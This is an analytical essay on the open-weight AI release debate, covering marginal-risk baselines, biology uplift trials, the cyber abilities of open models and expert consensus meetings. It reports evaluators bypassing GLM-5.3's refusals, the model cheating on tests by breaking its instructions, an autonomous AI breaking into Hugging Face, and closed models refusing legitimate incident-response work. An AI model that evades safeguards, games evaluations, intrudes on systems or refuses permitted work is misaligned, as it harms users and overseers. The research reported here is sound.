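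Whether a 63% increase is too much depends on the initial level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. The calculation also assumes that each release makes attackers more capable. If they use only the best model they can find, ten equally capable models may be little more dangerous than one. The objection that small increases add up is strongest when each new model is slightly better than the last.

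One solution is to fix the reference date. If developers in the example had to measure from the start, the second release would bring the total increase to 10.25% and fail the test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* discusses one such baseline, a world with only 2023-level technology, and recommends that developers state which kind they use. But a fixed date can block a model that is no better than one anybody can already download. Blocking it would add little safety and would penalize the developer for releasing second.

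Another solution is to cap the total increase in risk. If society would accept a 30% increase, it could allow five of the releases in the example but not a sixth. Somebody would have to measure the total, which is difficult because catastrophes are rare, and decide which developers could use the remaining allowance. If the total turned out to be too high, nobody could recall the models, so governments would need other ways to reduce the risk, such as better defences.

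Openness advocates reply that withholding one model changes little when equally capable ones are available. In the example, the tenth developer could prevent only the last 5% increase by withholding its model, and almost none of it if a rival published an equivalent model a month later. Meanwhile, hospitals, researchers and small companies would lose the benefits of the release.

Some closed developers use a similar argument about safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain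 more protective than the rival.

Williams and colleagues doubt that the total risk would stay the same. For misuse risk to stay the same, attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, would probably increase with the number of people using less protected models. A company also has to judge a competitor's safeguards from outside, and it may struggle to assess even its own.

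They add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison fits accidents better than misuse. An airline's safety rules still protect its passengers when a competitor's planes crash, but an attacker turned away by one AI developer can go to another.

*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum post, rejects the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. A comment on the post gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, and if one developer stopped, it would fall only to 96%. That developer's marginal risk is therefore about three percentage points, despite its 80% chance of causing a disaster, and would appear even smaller if its competitors were more reckless.

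The openness advocates' reply is persuasive as advice to one developer that cannot influence the others. It is much weaker as a rule for all developers, because they could all use it at once. A government that can regulate several developers has good reason to ask what would happen if they all held back, though its answer should account for the developers it cannot regulate.

### Baselines in the frameworks of 2026

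Companies still do not agree on a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they use several, including human performance, and warns that shifting baselines can hide a rise in absolute risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, marked Google DeepMind down for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment.

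Meta has moved away from the most permissive approach. Under its earlier framework, a model crossed the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without it. An equally capable rival model could therefore keep Meta's model below the threshold. Under the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier framework in April 2026, the test is whether a model would "substantially contribute". Meta still compares each model with a "reference class" of its own and outside models. Also in April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to make sure open versions of its new models would not add new levels of safety risk.

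Anthropic moved in the other direction on its general commitments. Its earlier policy promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that it dropped this promise because, if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic, which favours limits on powerful models, thus reasons much like openness advocates who say that one developer's restraint achieves little.

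For one threat, however, the policy uses a fixed baseline: a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023". The threat is that a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes their main aim to be candour about the overall risk, including when a model is dangerous but adds little to what already exists.

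In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend comparing a new model with existing tools and closed models, and setting the level of scrutiny accordingly:

- **Beyond the best closed models:** the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring after release.
- **Level with them:** standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
- **Well below them:** simplified tests and self-governance by the industry and its users.

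Under this scheme, a model that needs standardised tests today may need only simplified ones next year, even though it is just as dangerous. Concordia AI and Z.ai partly compensate with red lines that apply regardless of the comparison. They also want developers to treat open models as dangerous at a lower capability level than closed ones, to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and to review periodically whether cumulative progress calls for a different threshold.

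Concordia AI and Z.ai cite the delayed release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a middle course. Z.ai first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and then published the weights.

### Who has to prove what

Even people who agree on a baseline may find the evidence inconclusive. The decision then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Openness advocates generally want governments to show substantial marginal risk before restricting releases, while restriction advocates want developers to show that a release is acceptably safe before taking that irreversible step.

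Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They are more definite about open models, which they write developers should not release without evaluating the risks, including the risk that someone fine-tunes away the safeguards. This standard requires developers to look for risks but not to prove that a model is safe.

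*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. If he is right, strictly requiring proof of safety before release would block every capable open model, and openness advocates could fairly call it a ban. But if regulators strictly required proof of harm before blocking a release, any model whose dangers the tests had missed would get through.

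Zhang also reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring that model and restrict it later, but the developer of an open model could do neither.

Anthropic's policy proposes a standard between the two extremes. Developers near the frontier would make a "strong argument" that their systems will not make catastrophes significantly more likely, and third parties would judge whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss resembles such an argument. The company described a plausible attacker, tried to do what that attacker would do and published the results, but it made the final judgement itself.

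This kind of evidence is expensive to produce. OpenAI used its own training methods and assumed an attacker with a computing budget that few university groups could match. If every developer had to produce the same evidence, only the largest companies could afford to publish weights, which would worsen the concentration of power that openness advocates fear. Anthropic wants to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, and Concordia AI and Z.ai ask for only light testing of models well below the frontier.

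The two sides could therefore make the burden of proof depend on capability. Developers of weaker models could publish them unless somebody produced evidence of harm, while developers of the most capable models would have to justify releasing them. The two sides would still need to decide where to set the threshold and whether to change it each time a stronger model appears.

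## Gathering evidence on harm and defence

When the two sides set a capability threshold, someone has to measure whether a model has reached it and what people can do with a model that has. Researchers cannot stage a biological attack, so in biology they have mostly asked volunteers to do part of the work an attack would require, and compared those who had an AI model with those who did not. In cybersecurity they can test models directly on real software, and since the summer of 2026 they have also had real incidents to study.

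### Biology on paper

Ruth and Omar, the invented pair who disagreed about a release, both found that their disagreement depended on whether a model without its safeguards would help a novice make a pathogen much more than a web search would. The early studies of that question involved no laboratory work.

The 2023 MIT experiment had no web-only group. Gopal and colleagues told participants to type openly malicious requests into the two versions of Llama 2 side by side. This tests refusals well, though a real attacker would probably disguise the requests. The researchers' warning covered future models "no matter how robustly safeguarded", and their cheap removal of Llama 2's safeguards supports that part. The rest of the warning is a forecast that assumes would-be attackers mainly lack information.

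The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 included a web-only group and found no significant benefit from using a model. A sceptic could say that the models had added nothing, while a worried reader could say that they were too weak to show what later models might do. The studies tested only whether people could find information and plan procedures in writing, so they could not show whether a better plan leads to a better result in a laboratory.

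### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 paid four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the web, with AI tools blocked.

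Together, the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a short course on using chatbots, but no biology lessons. They were given goals without instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The models were closed, but the researchers used versions without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous questions. These versions are therefore a reasonable stand-in for an equally capable open-weight model running on someone's own machine.

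The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The models seemed to help more with individual tasks. With models, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was statistically significant.

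People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached the step in 21 cases. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models hindered people. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

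### Why both sides can cite the same trial

An openness advocate will start with the main result, which is that access to some of the best models of the time, with their filters off, did not help more novices complete the core tasks. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped.

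A restriction advocate will reply that the trial was too small to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only nine of the 153 participants finished. The researchers calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The models were also outdated by the time the results appeared. Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025, published in February 2026, and warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The objection is fair, but an openness advocate can reply that it applies to every careful experiment, because better models come out before a laboratory trial ends, so if results from old models never count as evidence, no trial could reassure a restriction advocate.

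The trial's results are mixed on whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. Openness advocates often argue that a model can supply facts but not hands-on skill. Growing cells depends heavily on that skill, and the researchers had expected novices to struggle, yet more than half of the web-only group succeeded and the models appeared to help most with this task. Assembling DNA depends more on getting written details right, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Poor information was therefore part of the obstacle in that task, and a more accurate model could remove that part.

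Other limits of the trial have opposite implications for real-world risk. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, so real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out. But the participants were novices, who often cannot tell when a model is wrong. People with training could catch the errors and might gain more from the model's help.

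The trial nearly tests Ruth and Omar's crux, but it could settle it only if they had agreed beforehand on what "much more help" meant. If they had chosen a doubling, the best estimate of 1.4 would favour Omar, but Ruth could point out that the plausible range includes 2. A larger trial would narrow the range. Hong and colleagues think researchers should first run bigger pilots to learn how many novices succeed without help, because a wrong guess at that number weakened this trial.

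### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave software flaws a low rating because they assumed that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

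Less than six months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download, had similar abilities. Z.ai had held back the model's weights for two weeks in August. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as close. According to Axios, Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and came just behind them at developing exploits.

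Fasano and colleagues also tested the safeguards and got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, and that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the tests, but other evaluators reported similar results. Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published an assessment ranking GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. When the non-profit SaferAI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it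 didn't*.

The safeguards' failure rate mainly shows that attackers don't need to train the refusals away, which they could have done even if the refusals had been stronger. How much GLM-5.3 helps an attacker also depends on the baseline. It offers much more help than a guarded Claude model, but its only advantage over GLM-5.2, which people could already download and which was just as compliant in SaferAI's test, is greater skill.

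Test scores can also misrepresent a model's skill. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular ran its own evaluations, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but also broke its instructions. If a model finds an answer by a forbidden shortcut, its score may overstate what it could do where no shortcut exists.

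In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, studied the period after Firefox's developers publish a security fix but before users receive it. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This weakens an argument for openness that Seger and colleagues had accepted for ordinary software, that a patch usually solves the problem. A published patch also reveals the flaw, and a capable model leaves users less time to install the patch before an attack. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes faster, which would help against attackers using any model.

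### A prediction that people could check

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally supports them, treated the alarm over GLM-5.3 as a forecast that could be checked. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Anthropic had warned that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread. GLM-5.3 then made comparable capabilities available to everyone. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that an accidental release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, speeding up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

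A run of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP. People in the industry called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but reported being nervous about it. Lambert wrote that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the whole industry had to change how it worked with software at great expense. Lambert also gave more credit to safety advocates who had described a new era of instability in measured terms. But finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox weakness, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a hostile website.

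Black October is weak evidence about open weights in particular. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers reported the two PHP flaws after audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. Researchers would probably have found those flaws even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. To blame open models for a rise in attacks, investigators would need to know which models the attackers used, and they often cannot tell.

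Lambert's exchange with critics was still unusually productive for this dispute. The two sides had made different predictions about what would happen if a model this capable became public, and both could compare them with events over the same months. They had not agreed on how bad the results would have to be to settle the dispute, so each could claim some support. Lambert admitted that "fine" had needed a definition from the start.

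### When closed models refused to help a victim

The best-known case of AI helping defenders followed a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The company found that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its internal network over a weekend and taken some credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

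The staff first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands, to leading closed models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

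The attack came from OpenAI's own models. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately loosened the same kind of safeguard that later blocked the clean-up. Loose safeguards on one closed developer's models therefore enabled the attack, and strict safeguards on another's slowed the response. Both facts count against the view that keeping weights private is enough to keep models safe.

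Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A closed developer could avoid the refusals without publishing its weights by giving verified defenders a version with fewer filters, much as Anthropic did for the partners in Project Glasswing. That would help a company that had already been vetted, but perhaps not one that seeks access only after discovering an intruder. The victim would also still have to send evidence outside the company, because running the model on its own machines requires the weights.

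Hugging Face also had skilled staff and the hardware to run a large model, which a school or small charity would lack. Glasswing is evidence for the other side's approach, because trusted defenders used a model that attackers did not have. The defenders found 10,000 vulnerabilities, but the value of that head start depends on how many the software's owners fixed before similar models became public.

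### How long the head start lasts

The lag between closed and open models limits how much time one developer gains by withholding its weights. Researchers measure this lag by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached that score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to a general index of ability. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so people quoting it can make it look larger or smaller by choosing the date.

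The gap in cyber skills seems to be larger. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months before. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. The low figure came from short tasks that test particular skills and the high one from long simulated attacks. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, to be about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

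Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates for general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds an estimate based on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

| Who estimated it | When | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills (GLM-5.2) | 4 to 7 months |
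| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 months |

The two cyber estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened between July and October. The choice of test can affect an estimate more than the date does. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. This may be because developers of open models tune them more closely to the public tests. If so, the smaller figures understate the gap.

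All these methods measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so they may have had longer to prepare than the measured gap. For example, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within about four months of Anthropic announcing it, but Anthropic must have had the model for some time before then. Dario Amodei had said in May, a month after the announcement, that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

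By June 2026, Uren (2026), writing in a security newsletter on the legal site Lawfare, thought that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over withholding Mythos moot. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took this as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could limit these abilities to well-meaning users. But a delay of a few months can still be useful if defenders take advantage of it. The estimates rule out only the idea that one company could keep such a capability out of reach for years by withholding its model.

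### Which factual disagreements moved

The evidence on biology has shifted modestly towards the position of openness advocates, but only for models up to mid-2025. Two years after the MIT experiment, much stronger models did not measurably help novices complete the core laboratory work. Restriction advocates can still argue that the next generation will be different, but both sides need a trial with newer models to show whether it is.

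The evidence on what open models can do in cybersecurity has shifted clearly towards the restriction advocates' view. By autumn 2026, Anthropic, CAISI and Epoch AI had all tested an open model with serious offensive skills. Lambert and Wiblin made different forecasts about whether such skills would cause disaster, and the first months after the model's release fitted Lambert's better.

The claim that closed models' safeguards fail so often that secrecy adds little protection is now weaker. The tricks that worked on Llama 2 in 2023 also worked on the closed models of the time. In 2026, however, tricks that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against guarded Claude models. Anthropic ran that comparison on its own product, so an outside group should repeat it. The strictness of such safeguards also caused a problem at Hugging Face that supporters of closed models had rarely considered.

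Whether publishing model weights helps attackers more than defenders remains unsettled. Evaluators have measured how well models can attack and defend, but hardly anyone has measured the effects in practice. The most useful figures would be how many of the flaws that defenders find with AI are fixed before attackers exploit them, and how often attackers are found to have used an open model for a task that a closed one would have refused.

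## Holding expert meetings that end in a joint text

Developers have to make decisions about model releases before anyone has finished measuring the effects. A meeting of experts can show which conclusions people on both sides already accept, though it cannot supply the missing measurements. It shows more when participants sign a joint text, because they have to accept every sentence in it, whereas speakers on a panel only need to explain their own views. A workshop in September 2023 used panels, and a private meeting in April 2024 used a joint text.

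### A day of panels

On 21 September 2023, Princeton and Stanford (2023) held an online workshop on open foundation models, meaning general-purpose open-weight models. The six-and-a-half-hour programme had a keynote and three sessions, on principles, practices and policy, each with talks, a panel and audience questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who organised the workshop, wrote in *Is the future of AI open or closed?* that open models "have a place in this mix", but that openness did not mean a free-for-all.

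Seven of the 13 speakers came from organisations that publish open models or promote open software, such as Meta, Mozilla and EleutherAI. None had written Seger's paper on the case for restriction, which came out the same month. *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2023) records that the speakers still disagreed.

They differed over how much developers should publish. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, said the company began every AI project intending to open-source each part of it. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face called openness a requirement of responsible development. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI argued that some developers, but not all, had to be radically transparent. William Isaac of Google DeepMind warned that releasing highly capable systems "is not costless". Isaac said developers are less able to steer a model after a very open release,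 but that other people know less about the model if the release is very closed.

Melanie Kambadur described how Meta had trained Llama 2 to match the leading closed models on safety. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who studies ways around safety filters, thought that both open and closed models had some "unpatchable bugs", and saw no guarantee that the closed ones were more secure. If he is right, a model could match the closed ones on safety and still be insecure.

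The policy panelists disagreed about what regulators should do first. Peter Cihon of GitHub thought the comparison with open-source software had limits, because developers of such capable models had greater responsibility. Cihon wanted the EU to require risk assessments and technical documentation from all developers of open models, with further duties above a threshold. Daniel Ho of Stanford first asked whether the marginal risk justified any regulation, and recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents. Earlier in the day, Mitchell Baker of Mozilla had pointed out that liability was unsettled even for ordinary software.

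The participants did not have to reconcile these positions. The workshop produced a recording and a recap, and contributed to the Stanford brief and the paper on marginal risk.

### Several days at Bellagio

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, had also held a meeting that produced no joint text. In November 2023 it spent three days with RAND discussing subjects such as model security and legal liability. Menaster (2024) reported the participants' perspectives in *Foundation Model Convening* as sole author, so they did not have to agree on the wording.

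In late April 2024, Carnegie brought experts to the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy for several days of structured discussion. Three months later, 18 people put their names to the resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which lists seven points of "emerging consensus" and 17 open questions.

The paper is most notable for its range of authors. They include Elizabeth Seger, who had led the 2023 paper arguing for restriction, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, who had co-authored the paper on marginal risk. Others worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Hugging Face and RAND. Peter Henderson of Princeton was the only author who had also spoken at the 2023 workshop.

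A useful test of a joint text is to ask of each point who had to give something up to sign it.

| Point, in brief | Who gives something up |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models both have a place, but a few models, mainly future ones, could warrant restricted release | Both sides |
| Openness is a spectrum, and publishing weights is only one part of it | Hardly anyone |
| Publishing weights tends to magnify a model's good and bad effects, but not in every case | Hardly anyone |
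| Release decisions should depend on marginal risks and marginal benefits | Both sides, until they have to choose a baseline |
| There is no compelling evidence that a major company released an open model it clearly should have withheld | Restriction advocates |
| Release decisions depend on tolerance for risk, which is a value judgement | Both sides |
| Open models are not the same thing as open-source software | Companies that use the "open source" label loosely |

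### Some future models could warrant restriction

Openness advocates made their largest concession here. They accepted that a "select subset" of models, including some not yet built, could be risky enough to justify a more restrictive release, and that developers need not wait for proof of harm. In return, restriction advocates accepted that open release was a positive and lasting part of AI development. They also agreed that, for the vast majority of models released so far, public access had caused no known harms that outweighed its apparent benefits.

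Bateman and colleagues recommend "precautionary friction" for the risky models. The term covers staged release and structured access, which developers can use to check their risk estimates before they consider publishing the weights. Friction slows a release without ruling it out, so the recommendation is close to Seger's earlier conclusion that developers should withhold some models "at least initially".

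The agreement is hard to apply because it sets no threshold for the select subset of models and doesn't say who decides. Ruth and Omar, the invented pair from earlier sections, could both sign it and then argue about whether the next model belongs to that subset. The text acknowledges that the real debate is about how to draw practical lines in specific cases.

Developers have since adopted friction more widely than a sceptic in 2024 might have expected. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the company's Aidan Clark explaining that "This one can't be deprecated". Z.ai likewise delayed GLM-5.3 a year later. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* sets out a longer sequence, in which a small group uses the model through the developer's service, then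 the public does so under monitoring, and the developer may then release the weights. Customers could also fine-tune the model on the company's computers before anyone downloads it. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that had nobody among the Bellagio authors, limited the abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model instead of people's access to it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training before publishing the weights. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. It still beat its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of this ability but didn't stop it. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish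 weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capabilities, which amounts to accepting that some models should not be open.

The phrase "future models" also came to apply to an actual model sooner than many readers might have assumed. As *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* notes, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, a closed model it released in 2025, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

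The strongest criticism of precautionary friction came from advocates of openness. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that companies are turning a temporary delay into a permanent gap by opening models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI had released the weights of gpt-oss two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5, and Meta had suggested it might keep its most capable future models closed. If every leading model needs friction and a better one always arrives before the friction ends, the public never gets the weights of a frontier model. The Bellagio text does not prevent this, because it sets no limit on how long friction should last.

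Yet the same commentary would accept compulsory outside testing before release, if necessary, and a documented decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. It would also restrict technology that has no plausible lawful use. It disagrees with the Bellagio signatories mostly about whether uncertainty alone can justify delay.

The claim that "rigid" camps were a thing of the past has held up worst. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a possible world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". Within days, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported an argument in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models altogether.

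### No release that a company clearly should have withheld

In 2023, members of the US Congress asked Meta to explain why it had released the weights of LLaMA, arguing that the release was dangerous. People who favoured some restrictions later signed the Bellagio paper, and so accepted that the evidence did not show that this release, or any other by a major company, was a clear mistake.

They claimed only that there was no "compelling" evidence of "major" companies making a mistake that was clear in retrospect. Bateman and colleagues call this judgement "tentative at best", because nobody knew how to assess a model's overall impact. They warn against taking it as proof that testing before release works. They also set aside small models, especially those designed to cause harm, as a known but neglected problem.

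Sexual images are an awkward case for the claim. Two months before the Bellagio meeting, the paper on marginal risk had found that open image models considerably worsened the abuse of real people. One of those models, Stable Diffusion, was popular. Skowron signed both papers, which are compatible if the harm did not clearly outweigh everything else people did with such models. But a victim of this abuse might judge that differently, and the Bellagio paper does not show how the harm was weighed.

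By 2026 there was more evidence of harm, though little of it identified a particular release as the cause. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports an estimate by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. DeepSeek's open models were popular with hackers because they performed well and were easy to customise, but researchers could not always tell which model the attackers had used. The increase also does not show what the same groups would have done with other models.

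Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, looks like a fairly easy case in cybersecurity. British and American government testers assessed it in July 2026, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack.

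GLM-5.3 is the harder case because of its offensive skills, but little public evidence emerged in its first months of attacks that depended on it. The Bellagio claim is therefore still defensible, but less comforting than it was in 2024. If investigators cannot tie attacks to a particular model, a company could release one it should have withheld, and the evidence might never become compelling.

### Risk tolerance is a value judgement

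By agreeing to this, openness advocates gave up the argument that a lack of proven harm is enough to require release, and restriction advocates gave up the argument that a frightening estimate is enough to forbid it. Both sides also have to defend how much risk and uncertainty they are willing to accept.

The signatories thought some decisions were better than others, and they wanted decision-makers to reason well, treat similar cases alike, consider more than profit and explain themselves publicly. They also observed that a fairly small number of mostly Western companies had been making these decisions by weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms, largely in private.

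The companies are less uniformly Western now, but they still decide whether and how to release their models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that release depends solely on developers' judgement, and the Centre for Future Generations likewise found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. Some developers now explain their decisions better than before. Thinking Machines published its reasons for releasing its Inkling models and described tests by four outside organisations. Readers can now disagree with the company's tolerance for risk, which is hard when a company keeps its reasoning private.

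This point also helps when an argument presents a value judgement as a rule of evidence. AI Frontiers argues that governments should restrict open models only when the evidence of risk reaches a minimum level of confidence. Choosing that level is a value judgement.

### Marginal risk, with benefits added

The six-step method of February 2024 measured only risk. The Bellagio text recommends that developers assess marginal benefits as well, and that they test more capable models more rigorously. It leaves the choice of baseline to further research.

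People have since filled that gap in different ways. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open-weight models, while the government testers compared Kimi K3 with the top US models. Thinking Machines added that matching existing models is not enough, because a new model might still make harmful abilities easier to use. It also had Apollo Research look for scheming and sabotage, so its assessment covered the loss-of-control risks that the six-step method had excluded. In its account, Thinking Machines describes the benefits of open weights but does not measure them.

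Bateman and colleagues also want more monitoring after release for more capable models, but they say that monitoring open-weight models is extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current technology. These statements are consistent only if developers do most of the monitoring before they publish the weights, while people use the model through a service. Accepting both statements therefore means accepting much of the case for staged release.

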